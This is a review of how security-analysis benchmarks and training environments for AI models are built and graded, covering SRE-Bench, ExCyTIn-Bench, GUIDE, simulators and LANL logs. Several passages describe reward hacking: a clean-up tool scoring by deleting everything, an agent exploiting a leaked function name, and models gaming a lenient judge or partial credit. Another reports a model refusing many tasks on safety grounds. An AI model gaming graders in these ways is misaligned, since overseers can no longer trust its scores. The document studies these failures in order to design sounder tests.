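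Tests of whether the program still works can also pass incorrect patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 machine-written patches for ordinary software bugs, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. When the auditors ran all the developers' available tests, 68 patches failed. Newly generated tests showed that 260 behaved differently from the developers' own patches. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because it was unclear what the program was supposed to do.

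Even this imperfect double test is often unavailable. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), which concerns copying security fixes to other versions of a program, started with 634 cases. It confirmed for only 45 of them that the program built, the developers' test ran, and the official fix stopped a working exploit.

### Expert labour in building the task

Defenders often have to work out what malicious software does without its source code, using only the binary, the compiled program that a computer runs. This is called reverse engineering. An analyst's written explanation would be hard to grade, so Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, built SRE-Bench, a test whose tasks a model can complete only if it has understood the program. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours on the test. They wrote 19 programs from scratch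 and compiled them in different ways, many with protections against analysis, to produce 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks, and a program grades all 1,572 tasks by fixed rules.

Four of the 19 programs imitate malware. Each installs six kinds of malicious behaviour, such as encrypting files or contacting an attacker's server, all confined to a test area. The model must write a clean-up tool. The grader plants harmless files, runs the malware, records the damage and then runs the tool. The tool earns a point for each behaviour if it removes it, stops it from returning and leaves the harmless data alone. A tool that changes anything that predates the infection loses all six points, because an early audit found that a tool could score well by deleting everything. File names and keys change on every run, so a model cannot write the answers into its tool.

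The experts used other models to search for shortcuts like this throughout development. In an early version of another program, an agent found a hidden function by searching for its name, which the experts had left in the binary as readable text. They removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks. The grading needs no human judgement because people put so much effort into it beforehand, as one would expect from Wei's account of verification.

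Some tasks need fewer resources, but they test less. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) includes 12 small programs generated from templates, and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of them within three submissions. On SRE-Bench, the same model completed all six tasks for only 10 of the 262 binaries. Spence and colleagues also tested it on a small compression program of about 1,100 lines. It solved all eight versions of that program, but only three of eight versions of the full-sized compressor.

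GPT-6-Astra, the best model in the public test, completed all six tasks for 149 (82.3%) of the 181 binaries for which it produced a gradable result. It produced no gradable result for another 81, mostly because it refused the work on safety grounds. On the malware, it averaged 5.72 points out of six, compared with 2.06 for GPT-5.6-Sol. With its safeguards off and no limit on spending, it fully solved 88.0% of binaries on an average attempt and 99.2% at least once in four attempts.

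SRE-Bench is a test, and its binaries are private. A training set would need far more variety than 19 programs can offer. At roughly 260 hours per program, 1,000 programs of this quality would take one person about 150 years of full-time work, though reusable tools and models could reduce that considerably.

### Work done before the task starts

These tasks begin after someone has already worked out much of what an analyst would need to find out. A model can earn credit for answering T1566 (phishing) when the text it is given already describes staff typing passwords into a fake page. The analyst in the phishing incident first had to decide that the strange login wasn't just an employee on holiday, then establish from the mail and web logs that staff had entered their passwords. Iranmanesh and colleagues state that they study "repair, not triage", and the SRE-Bench clean-up task starts from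 a known infection.

CTI-REALM is closer to an analyst's real work, but its instructions already describe the behaviour to detect. When Chakraborty and colleagues removed five models' tools for reading threat reports, the models' total scores fell by 0.08 to 0.15. Most of that drop came from the marks for choosing a report, which the models could no longer earn. Their detection-quality scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.07. So reading the reports and working out what to look for, a large part of the real job, had little effect on the quality of the detection rules.

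An analyst working on real malware also has no grader to check the model's answers. In the unrestricted SRE-Bench runs, GPT-6-Astra succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 69 binaries. In cases like these, the analyst would have to work out which attempt to trust.

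## How can an investigation be turned into questions with known answers?

When researchers stage an attack on a monitored network, the security software raises alerts, and each alert names the accounts, machines or files involved. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) uses those names as an answer key. A model receives a database of security logs and a question, such as which account an intruder used. A verifier compares the model's answer with the name in the alert.

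### Eight attacks on a fictional ski company

Microsoft demonstrates its security products on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company with its own tenant, or private customer area, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The tenant has simulated everyday activity and a full set of security monitors. Wu and colleagues staged eight attacks there, each copied from a documented real attack. The eight include a ransomware campaign, the takeover of email accounts for fraud, and the manipulation of financial records. The shortest lasted 11 minutes and the longest more than five days.

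The main database has 57 tables covering sign-ins, email, network traffic, cloud activity and the programs running on each machine. Most hold raw events, while a few hold the alerts raised by detection rules and the incidents that group those alerts. For each question, the model normally gets only the records from the period of one attack, about 365,000 rows on average. A continuous log of all 44 days has 14.3 million rows.

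The researchers first considered having a language model read everything about an incident and write questions. These questions were generic and ignored the links between events. Some had no definite answer, and others tested security knowledge that the logs did not contain.

They then looked at how analysts work. An analyst starts with one alert, picks an account or machine listed in it, searches for other alerts involving that account or machine, and repeats. This process can be represented as a bipartite graph, which is a network with two kinds of points and links only between points of different kinds. Here the points are alerts and entities, such as accounts, machines, files and IP addresses. Each alert record already lists its entities, so a program can build the graph.

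### From three alerts to one question

One sample path in the researchers' prompts runs through three alerts from the same evening:

- **Alert A:** someone ran ntdsutil, a Windows tool that can copy a company's store of account data.
- **Alert B:** someone managed the company's cloud resources from the address of a proxy service, which hides a user's location.
- **Alert C:** a user whose sign-in looked risky carried out suspicious operations in the cloud.

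Alert A also lists a PowerShell process, PowerShell being a Windows program for running commands. The graph then looks like this:

PowerShell process — **Alert A** — machine vnevado-dc — **Alert B** — address 185.220.101.1 — **Alert C** — user ID 6c16dea3…

To make a question, a program picks a start alert and an end alert, here A and C. As background, it uses up to two of the start alert's entities, choosing those farthest from the end alert. Here it picks the PowerShell process, which is five links from alert C, over the machine, which is only three. The answer is the end alert's entity farthest from the start alert, here the user ID, which is five links from alert A. These choices make the route as long as possible.

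A language model then writes the question, with instructions not to reveal the answer. For this graph, it might write: "A PowerShell process ran ntdsutil, possibly to collect account data. As part of the same incident, a user carried out suspicious operations in the cloud. What is that user's ID?" The model chooses only the question's wording, since the graph already determines the answer. The model also records the shortest path as a three-step solution: the machine, the proxy address and the user ID.

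Any alert can serve as the start or the end, so the number of questions grows with the square of the number of alerts. The eight attacks yield 7,542 questions, with 4,624 from one attack and only 16 from another. The researchers set aside 589 for testing, with at most 100 from any one attack.

The large total overstates the variety available for training, because the same accounts and machines recur throughout each attack. Wu and colleagues recognised that a model could memorise paths and "cheat" on the test questions, so they chose a split in which the training and test paths share few links. Both sets still come from the same eight attacks.

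### Credit for intermediate findings

At each turn the model can either query the database or submit an answer. In the main tests it has 25 turns, and it earns nothing if it has not submitted an answer by then. A correct answer earns 1. If the answer is wrong, the verifier can check whether it mentions any of the intermediate entities in the recorded solution. The last one before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.4², or 0.16, and the next 0.4³, or 0.064. The credits add up. For the sample question, the rewards are:

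| What the submitted answer contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| The right user ID | 1 |
| A wrong user ID, the proxy address and the machine | 0.56 |
| A wrong user ID and the proxy address | 0.40 |
| A wrong user ID and the machine | 0.16 |
| Only a wrong user ID | 0 |

The partial credits cannot add up to more than 0.4 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67, however long the path is, so a wrong answer always earns less than a right one. But most paths are short. Of the 589 test questions, 46 have no intermediate entity and 413 have only one.

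The verifier checks the submitted answer for these entities and ignores the queries. A model that finds the proxy address but submits only a wrong user ID gets no reward. If it adds the address to the same wrong answer, it gets 0.4. Wu and colleagues call this a process reward, but it works as an outcome reward with partial credit, so GRPO would reinforce useless queries along with useful ones.

GRPO also weakens the effect of the discount. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight earns 0.4 and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.132, so the advantage of that attempt is (0.4 − 0.05) / 0.132, or +2.65. An attempt that earned 1 would get the same advantage if the other seven earned 0. The discount matters when a group contains both full and partial successes. If one attempt earns 1, one earns 0.4 and six earn 0, the advantages are about +2.44, +0.67 and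 −0.52.

### Scores since July 2025

When the researchers first released the test in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with an average reward of 0.368. In October, Microsoft reported an average of 0.562 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, with lower settings reducing performance by nearly 19%. The 2026 version of the paper gives 0.582 for GPT-5.1 and 0.606 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models date from November 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the abilities of late-2026 models.

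The average of 0.606 includes partial credit, so it does not mean that the model answered 61% of the questions correctly. Scores also varied widely between attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on the email account takeover but 0.491 on an intrusion that began with a phishing link.

Some of the difficulty comes from the database. Its tables have about 1,700 columns in total, and the model has to look up their names as it works. Across models, the share of queries that succeeded correlated with the reward at 0.86. A model could therefore raise its score considerably by learning Microsoft's table layout. That would help an analyst who uses the same products, but it would not make the model better at judging evidence.

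Repeated attempts by the same model often receive different scores, as GRPO requires. GPT-4o averaged about 0.29 on a single attempt and about 0.62 when the researchers ran it up to ten times per question and kept the best result. An analyst could not get the higher score in practice, because choosing the best attempt requires the answer key.

### Removing the alert tables

Wu and colleagues also varied which tables GPT-4o could search, this time with a limit of 15 turns:

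| Tables available | Average reward, attack period only | Average reward, all 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs and alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

Removing the raw logs, which contain most of the evidence, raised the reward by more than three-quarters. Every answer comes from an alert's list of entities, so restricting the model to the alert tables gives it far fewer places to search without removing any answers. The reward can therefore favour a model that learns to look up alerts over one that learns to reconstruct an attack from raw events.

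Advice on where to look had a similar effect on a weaker model. When the researchers' prompt recommended starting from the incident and alert tables, GPT-4o-mini's reward rose from 0.165 to 0.290, while GPT-4o's rose only from 0.260 to 0.273. Analysts start from alerts, so the advice is sound, but it would not help against an intruder who hadn't set off any alerts.

Stronger models also depend on the alerts. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) adapted the test to 84 questions and required an exact match with the stored answer. The largest of the three security models tested, with about 800 billion parameters, answered 72.6% correctly with all tables and 39.3% without the alert and incident tables. The score of a model with 30 billion parameters fell from 57.1% to 16.7%, and that of one with 4 billion fell from 31.0% to 11.9%. These percentages are not comparable with the official rewards, which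 include partial credit. Removing the tables may also have made some questions impossible to answer, if the answer appeared only there.

Searching all 44 days instead of one attack's period made much less difference than changing the tables. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which tend to include times that indicate where in the log to look. A later test, *APTInvestBench* (2026), varies the available evidence more systematically. It keeps the incident and the reference actions the same under seven conditions. One condition removes the independent network records, leaving only what sensors on the machines recorded.

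### What the alerts leave out

The researchers staged the attacks, so they could know what the attackers did, but their answer key contains only the activity that triggered detection rules. As a result, a step that raised no alert cannot be the answer to a question. A key built this way would have missed the attacks at the supercomputing centre that set off no relevant alert.

The graph method also discards some alerts, because the researchers keep only the larger group when an incident's alerts fall into separate groups with no entity in common. This removes the parts of an attack that are hardest to connect, where an analyst might most want help. An alert can also be wrong. If harmless activity triggered a rule during an attack and the alert joined the graph, an innocent user's account could become a "correct" answer.

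### One recorded path among many

A correct answer earns full marks however the model reached it, but a wrong answer earns partial credit only for entities on the recorded path. A model that traced the user in the sample question through email logs but submitted the wrong ID would get no credit for the evidence it found there.

The length of the recorded path is also a poor measure of difficulty. The average reward was 0.347 for questions with one link, 0.249 for three links and 0.237 for five, but 0.328 for seven. The researchers suspect that some of the long paths have shortcuts through the raw logs that the graph does not show. Only 31 questions had seven links, so the rise may also be due to chance.

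If the reward ignores how a model reached its answer, the model can earn full marks for a conclusion it has not supported. In one published run, GPT-4o had to start from a suspicious sign-in and identify the account involved in a suspicious mailbox rule. It found the user who had signed in, then an alert about a malicious link, and submitted an account identifier from that alert. The answer was right, but none of its 16 actions searched for the mailbox rule. It had assumed that the same account was involved in the sign-in and the rule. In the phishing incident, where the attacker had ten accounts, that assumption could easily have led it to the wrong account.

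The researchers gave some models a worked example with a similar weakness. The question concerns a PowerShell command on a particular machine. A search of the alert evidence for that machine finds nothing, so the model in the example removes the machine's name from the search and submits an account that appears in the new results. Models that imitate this example may learn to loosen a search until it returns some answer.

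### A model judge for short answers

The environment can check answers by matching text, but Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. Models often put the answer inside a sentence or gave a full email address when the key contained only the username, and simple matching would have marked these answers wrong. The researchers checked 163 of the judge's results by hand. The model had submitted an answer in 132 of these, and the judge graded all 132 correctly (56 right and 76 wrong), so its true error rate is probably below about 2.3%.

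That check used models that had not trained against the judge. A model in training could exploit one of the judge's rules, which is to accept an answer containing two IP addresses if one of them is right. The security experts the researchers consulted considered this reasonable, since narrowing a search to two addresses helps an analyst. But unless the judge limits the number of candidates, a model could learn to submit longer and longer lists, as it could with *Minerva*'s reward for naming hacking groups. Requiring a fixed answer format and an exact match would be safer for training, because the answers are short and the model would soon learn the format.

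### Answering a question and deciding what to ask

Every question starts from an alert that belongs to an attack, and the question specifies what to find. For the phishing incident, a question might mention the strange login and ask which account sent the message about the supplier's bank details. The analyst who opened the login alert did not know the message existed.

None of the questions has the answer "nothing malicious happened here", so a model trained on them would never earn a reward for closing a false alarm. It would also practise choosing which of several leads to follow first only while searching for an answer it already knows exists. *DiagChain* (2026), a later test in which models reconstruct whole attacks, describes a wider move towards open-ended threat hunting and replayed incidents. It also argues for scoring how models use evidence and choose tools, as well as their final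 answers.

### Attempts to train on the questions

Wu and colleagues recommend their environment for reinforcement learning, but their training experiment used supervised fine-tuning. They collected 253 successful runs by four models and trained GPT-4o to imitate them, keeping two of the eight attacks out of the training data. The average reward over all eight attacks hardly changed, from 0.293 to 0.298. On the two held-out attacks it fell, from 0.293 to 0.241 on one and from 0.364 to 0.091 on the other.

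The second fall looks large because that attack has only 11 questions, and it amounts to three fewer right answers. The first is more informative because it is based on 82 questions. The researchers conclude that the model had become too specialised in the training attacks, and they suggest trying RLVR instead. Reinforcement learning might not solve this problem, since a model could also earn rewards by memorising the accounts and tables of a few attacks.

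General security training did not help much either. Mayoral-Vilches's smallest model had learned from a larger model on a separate collection of security tasks. Of the 84 adapted questions, it answered 26 correctly with all tables and 10 without the alert and incident tables. The general-purpose model it was built from answered 25 and 9 correctly, respectively.

Microsoft also says in its announcement that its own security models "rely on feedback from ExCyTIn" to reveal weaknesses in areas such as finding data, but it does not describe training them on the rewards.

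Jaglan and Barnes (2025), in *Continual Learning, Not Training*, improved a model's results without changing its parameters. GPT-5 monitored GPT-5-mini's attempts at the 98 questions about the ransomware attack and wrote advice, which the software stored and supplied for later, similar questions. GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 33.7% to 54.1%, while average tokens per question fell by 45%. Some of this gain may have come from details of the attack stored in the advice, because the advice and the test questions concerned the same incident. When the researchers applied the same advice to a different attack, without updating it, the success rate rose from 28% to 41%, which is better evidence that the advice helps with other attacks.

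However, they counted any reward of at least 0.4 as a success. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, a wrong answer that mentions the last intermediate entity earns 0.4, so some of these successes may have been wrong answers.

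## Where do realistic incident records come from?

ExCyTIn-Bench drew all its answers from eight attacks staged in one fictional company's Azure tenant. A model can memorise eight incidents, so developers need many more. Each incident needs to be set among the normal activity of a working network and come with a reliable record of what happened. Four kinds of source can supply such incidents.

| Source | Realism | Certainty of the truth | Privacy | Cost | Risk of leakage |
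|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of working SOCs | High, but dates quickly | Analysts' opinions; undetected attacks are missing | Serious problem | Cheap to collect, expensive to clean | Low while private, higher once public |
| Attacks staged on a monitored network | Real systems, scripted users | High for the steps that someone labelled | Few concerns | Machines and experts for every attack | Grows after publication |
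| Laboratory traffic captures | Low, often old | High in principle, with labelling errors | Few concerns | Almost free to reuse | Highest |
| Simulators | Depends on the design | Complete | No real people | Expensive to build, cheap to run | Low for single incidents, but attack patterns repeat |

Leakage here means that the model's training data included the test incidents or descriptions of them. A good score may then reflect memorization rather than skill.

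### A million graded incidents

*AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes GUIDE, the largest public collection of real security incidents at the time. It covers two weeks at 6,100 organisations in one region, all customers of Microsoft's security products. It contains about a million incidents, 1.6 million alerts and 13 million pieces of evidence, such as the accounts, files and addresses in the alerts. The customers' analysts graded each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive (suspicious but harmless activity, or merely informational activity). For 26,000 alerts, the data also include how the customer responded, for example by isolating a machine.

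An intrusion enters GUIDE only if a detector raises an alert and an analyst then grades the incident. A two-week sample from the same region contained about 4.7 million incidents, so GUIDE probably holds only about a fifth of the region's incidents. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that analysts do not grade all kinds of incident, which biases any model that learns from the grades. Attacks that set off no relevant alert, like the four at the supercomputing centre, are missing altogether, so a reward built on GUIDE can't penalise a model for overlooking them.

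The researchers put 70% of the incidents in a training set and 30% in a test set, and spread each organisation and detection rule across both. This makes the test easier than handling incidents from a new customer, because a model can learn that a certain rule at a certain company nearly always raises false alarms and use this in the test. That knowledge is useful at the same company, but a test score that relies on it is weak evidence of how the model would do elsewhere.

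Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026) avoided this problem in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* by adding a second kind of label. Experts reviewed the incident queues of 499 organisations in GUIDE and ranked the 20 incidents in each queue that most needed attention, for a total of 9,980. The data is split so that no organisation appears in more than one part. However, the experts had the full details of each incident, and only the anonymised records are public. A model trained on the public data therefore has to reproduce rankings that may depend on details missing from those records.

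Real incident data also goes out of date. Freitas and colleagues tested ranking methods, including one that scores an incident by how many rare features it has. Its top ten matched the experts' top ten 98.9% of the time on GUIDE but 79.3% on live queues. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly, because GUIDE is a snapshot from before customers connected so many products and rules of their own, which made the queues noisier. For the same reason, a high score on GUIDE may not carry over to a SOC today.

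*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, lists what a realistic public dataset would need. The GUIDE dataset has alerts from many kinds of system and analysts' verdicts on them. It lacks records of the investigations, background on each organisation (such as which machines are critical) and at least six months of data, enough to show how threats and habits change. According to the survey, no public dataset supplies these three things.

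### Traces of analysts at work

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, set out to record analysts' investigations. With the company Fluency Security, they collected several thousand cases from working SOCs, covering ten scenarios such as odd cloud logins, changes to account permissions and suspicious commands. They describe a record for each alert that contains the raw telemetry, the analyst's actions and searches, the reasoning along the way and the final decision.

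The label records whether the alert needed action. If it did not, a second label gives one of four reasons: the behaviour was expected, the detection rule was flawed, the data was wrong, or the evidence was insufficient. GUIDE has no equivalent of the last label. With that label, a reward could credit a model for recognising that the evidence cannot settle a case, instead of forcing it to guess.

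These traces would be valuable, but the paper leaves some doubt about what they contain. It lists fields for the alert, the rules that fired and their risk scores, but none for an analyst's steps. Wei and colleagues also say they are releasing the data, but they give no address for it.

Even a complete trace is limited as a training environment because it contains only the results of the searches the analyst ran. In the phishing incident, a model might request the door log when the analyst had looked only at the calendar, and the trace would not contain it. Developers could use the trace to train a model to imitate the analyst, or to score a verdict reached from the same evidence. They would need the underlying logs to reward a different line of investigation.

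### What anonymisation removes, and what it leaves

Incident logs are the data organisations are least willing to share, because they contain employees' names, the network's layout and sometimes an account of how an intruder got in. A vendor such as CrowdStrike can learn from detections its own analysts have labelled, but outsiders have to rely on what companies can safely publish.

For GUIDE, Microsoft first passed sensitive values through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same scrambled output. It then replaced the hashes with random identifiers. Without the second step, anyone could hash a list of likely usernames and look for matches. Microsoft also added noise to the timestamps to make it harder to link a record to a known event.

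When random identifiers replace email addresses, a model can still tell that the same account appears in two alerts, but it cannot notice that an address imitates the payroll department's. Noise in the timestamps can also change the order of events. In the phishing case, the clerk visits the false page at 9:04 and the strange login follows at 9:17. If the noise reversed the two, the explanation would no longer make sense.

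*From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict between usefulness and privacy in logs from a financial company's SOC. The researchers prepared 16,009 records from eight sources, replaced sensitive terms consistently and built 37 exercises for trainee analysts. The exercises worked only if events stayed in order and the same account or machine was recognisable across logs.

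That consistency also makes it easier to identify the people in the data. If the clerk becomes "user 17" throughout, someone who knows that the company nearly paid a fraudulent invoice that Tuesday could find user 17, then read everything else user 17 did. Unusual values also make people easier to identify, and 56.86% of the distinct values for accounts, machines and similar entities in the financial company's logs occurred only once. An automated scan also found 191 file paths that appeared to contain a user's name and 10,177 occurrences of public internet addresses.

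Barbieri and colleagues therefore kept the logs private until they could review and rewrite them. A scan of a companion set of 200 incident summaries produced no findings, partly because the researchers had already removed the fields that identified people, places and internal systems. Removing those fields made the summaries safer but left less of the data an investigator would search.

Random identifiers protect the customers in anonymised records, but they don't stop test labels from leaking into a model's training data. GUIDE's training and test files are both on a public website, so a later model may have trained on the test labels.

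### Staged attacks and old traffic

Researchers who stage an attack avoid most of the privacy problem, because the employees are fictional. They can also label activity that raised no alert. Tsegai and colleagues based their alert-triage test on logs in which individual events have attack labels. They replayed those logs through Wazuh, a security monitoring program, and matched the resulting alerts to the labelled events. Replaying the logs also lets a model search for evidence that nobody had selected in advance, which a fixed trace of an analyst's work does not allow.

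Someone still has to label the records. DARPA staged intrusions in its Transparent Computing programme, and one monitored machine produced 41.35 million events in 11 days. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detection methods on these records using other researchers' labels, which covered only three of the five attacks. A verifier that relied on these labels would penalise a model for correctly reporting either of the other two attacks.

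Laboratory captures record network traffic, either as packets or as flows, which summarise connections. DARPA 2000, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, is one of the oldest still in use. In its first scenario, an intruder scans a simulated air-force network, looks for machines running a vulnerable administration service, breaks into them, installs attack software and uses it to flood a target with traffic. The laboratory scripted the attack, so the purpose of each stage is known. Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) used this scenario in *I²C-GRPO* to train a model for judging alerts, and tested it partly on newer captures.

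CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is a collection of network traffic that a Canadian intelligence agency and a university institute produced together. It has about 16 million flows and seven kinds of attack, including password guessing, flooding and infiltration. Labels in such collections usually follow the attack schedule, so any connection from the attacking machine to a victim during the attack counts as malicious. The label is wrong if, for example, the connection fails before it carries anything harmful. Researchers later rebuilt the flows from the packets and corrected such labels, so results on the original and corrected versions aren't directly comparable.

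Even if the labels were correct, these traffic captures would not be records of analysts' work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* points out that they contain flows, not alerts, and that no analyst has judged them. To get alerts, researchers have to run the traffic through detection software, and their choice of software and settings affects which alerts appear and therefore how hard the task is.

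High scores on captures are hard to interpret. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 98 of 100 alerts from a public dataset called TII-SRC-23, including all 50 false alarms. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 50 right, and in a SOC where one alert in 1,000 is an attack, that rate would produce almost 60 false alarms for every real attack. The score also doesn't show whether GPT-5 had already read about the dataset. For DARPA 2000, descriptions of the attack have been public for more than 25 years and could be in a model's training data.

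### A simulated company with a label on every event

Canale wrote a program that generates a whole company's logs, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The default company has 200 people, 343 laptops and other devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day, including sign-ins, code reviews, database queries and the commands that programs run.

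The simulator inserts 26 types of attack. In one, a colleague approves a sensitive change within seconds of the request, and someone immediately updates a running job. In another, an employee uses emergency access when there is no emergency. Because the simulator creates every event, it can record which attack, if any, each event belongs to, even if a detector would miss it. It also labels harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage, so researchers can see what caused a model to raise a false alarm.

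A new random seed produces new people, devices, schedules and attack times, so a developer can generate as many incidents as needed for training. Canale can also change one property of the simulated company, such as how late the logs arrive, while keeping the rest the same, which allows a controlled comparison that no private network offers. The detection experiments on simulated data ran on a laptop.

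The simulator can only contain attacks that its author thought of. Canale wrote 16 attack types, tuned a set of detection rules on them and then wrote ten more. The tuned rules detected 85% of the attacks in the first group but 22% of those in the second. A model trained on all 26 types could show the same drop on a 27th, however many seeds were used in training.

### Tests for realism and for shortcuts

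Canale tested the simulator's realism by comparing its statistics with those of other data. For infrastructure, the comparison was with a 2011 record of jobs on Google's machines. In both, a task can finish, fail or be stopped in several other ways. The two mixes of outcomes had a total-variation distance of 0.036, so moving 3.6% of the tasks to a different category would make them identical. The match is partly due to Canale having adjusted the simulator to fit that record.

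The simulated people were less convincing. Canale used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly activity was spread among them. The coefficient is 0 when everyone is equally active and approaches 1 when a few people account for nearly all the activity. It was 0.05 in the simulator and between 0.25 and 0.70 in the reference data. This difference matters for detection because unusually busy employees are a common source of false alarms. A setting that makes the simulated people differ more raised the coefficient to 0.39, and the detection methods still ranked in the same order.

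The simulator matched the daily rhythm of web use in the CERT r4.2 dataset fairly well, but that dataset is also synthetic, so the match is weak evidence that either one resembles a real company. The simulator differed from real logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) on every measure of human activity. Weekend activity was 12% of the weekday level in the simulator and 68% at LANL, where some "user" accounts belong to automated processes.

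A dataset can look realistic and still give its attacks away. If the program wrote attack events with longer identifiers, or always on the exact minute, a model could earn the full reward without learning anything about security. Canale checked for such shortcuts by training simple classifiers to separate attack events from normal ones using one kind of information at a time. The measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random attack event above a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance:

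| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | 0.50 |
| Which fields are present | 0.61 |
| Timing | 0.63 |
| Content of the fields | 0.72 |

Identifiers did not help the classifiers, and content helped them most, as it should. Timing and the choice of fields helped a little, and a larger model might combine such clues better. An average over all events can also hide an attack type that is easy to recognise, and Canale notes that several types remain easy to recognise from their content. Still, the test takes little effort, and running it on detection-rule numbers alone would have exposed the two web-server rules that identified nearly all the attacks in Tsegai and colleagues' sample.

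### Real logins at Los Alamos

LANL's data provide a harder test. The release covers several kinds of log, but Canale used only the 1.05 billion login records, which span 58 days on the laboratory's network. During that time a red team, a group of authorised attackers, broke into accounts, and its logins are labelled. Canale allowed each detection method ten false alarms a day, as a rough limit on what analysts can handle.

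In the simulator, a method that combines weak signals about the same account or machine found 49% of attacks within that limit, and the best method found 71%. At LANL, neither the signal-combining method nor the other standard methods found any of the 169 red-team cases, even with 100 false alarms a day. The only alert that caught red-team activity came after Canale added a neural network that looks for unlikely connections between accounts and machines. The alert's evidence covered 19 of the 169 cases, at a rate of 7.5 false alarms a day.

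The formula for combining signals helps to explain the failure. It reduces the weight of a signal whose rule fires often:

**weight = signal's score / (1 + firings per day / 10)**

A rule that fires 10 times a day keeps half its score. At LANL, the signals for a user's first use of a machine fired about 32,000 times a day, because legitimate users constantly use machines that are new to them. At that rate, the formula divides the score by about 3,200. The red team's logins produced the same signal as legitimate ones, and the methods had no second kind of log that might have distinguished the two.

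The LANL test does not prove that the simulator's results are wrong, because it used one kind of log and no list of who owns which machine, whereas the simulator supplies 35 kinds and perfect records of ownership. Results from a real company's full set of logs might fall between the two. But attacks are also far more common in the simulator, which has about 35 a day among 200 people, or one for every 12,000 events, compared with roughly one red-team case for every 5.5 million logins at LANL. For these reasons, Canale describes the simulator's positive results as best cases.

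### Real background with known attacks

People can be certain about activity they controlled, such as a scripted attack or a simulated employee. But much of the difficulty of real logs comes from activity that nobody planned or documented, like the forgotten scanner that appeared to attack the supercomputing centre on 573 days. Steps that make the truth more certain, such as replacing staff with scripts or removing events that nobody can explain, therefore tend to remove some of that difficulty. Labelling real activity afterwards can recover some certainty, but it takes an analyst's time and is limited by the available evidence.

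LANL's data combine the two by placing known attacks in real activity. This gives a much more credible estimate of false alarms than a simulator can, because the harmless oddities are genuine. The data also show which attacks a model missed. The drawback is that every login outside the red team's list counts as harmless, although there are a billion of them and nobody has checked. If a real intruder had been on the network at the same time, a model that flagged the intruder would lose reward for a correct detection. Using real activity also brings back the privacy problem. For instance, the release of LANL's data omits the start time, so Canale had to shift LANL's daily pattern until it best fitted the simulator's before comparing them.

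Sending a red team into a working network is expensive and risky, and it produces only as many attacks as the team has time for. It is cheaper to record an attack on a test network and insert its events into the working network's logs. Developers can place the same attack in many weeks of logs and choose how rare attacks should be, with more of them for training and a realistic share for testing. But the inserted events may have slightly different clocks, software versions or naming conventions, and a model could learn to detect them from these differences. The logs will also lack the attack's side effects, such as a colleague calling the help desk about a locked account or a server slowing down under the extra load.

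Canale's shortcut test suits this design well. If a simple classifier can separate the inserted events from the background by their timing or format alone, a model in training will probably learn the same difference. Inserting harmless staged activity, such as scripted routine maintenance by an administrator, in the same way would make those differences a less reliable sign of an attack.

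## Can analysts' past verdicts serve as the answer key?

Analysts give a verdict on every alert they triage, so a working SOC produces an answer key as a by-product. A verifier only has to compare the model's verdict with the analyst's. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way at CrowdStrike, whose software monitors customers' laptops and servers.

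### Eight weeks of verdicts

CrowdStrike calls its alerts detections. Each one describes a program that ran on a Windows computer, including the command that started it, the programs that launched it, how common the file is, and the percentage of detections that analysts have confirmed as threats. Some also include a note from the company's threat hunters. Analysts had marked every detection as malicious or benign.

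The researchers trained the model on 388,336 detections from eight weeks. They used 59,162 from the next two weeks as validation data to choose between versions of the model, then tested the chosen version on 42,686 from the week after that. This order matches real use, where a model always judges alerts newer than those it learned from.

The model, NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano, received a reward of 1 if it wrote its reasoning and a label in the required format and the label matched the analyst's. Otherwise it received 0. The work had four stages: searching for a good prompt, self-training, GRPO, and training a separate model to estimate confidence.

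### A prompt made of thresholds

In the first stage, a larger model repeatedly read Nemotron's attempts, proposed changes to the prompt and kept the changes that scored well. The researchers' hand-written prompt was 62.0% accurate on the validation data. Optimising only for accuracy raised this to about 87.5%, but turned the prompt into a decision tree with fixed numerical rules, such as answering "benign" whenever prevalence was 70 or more.

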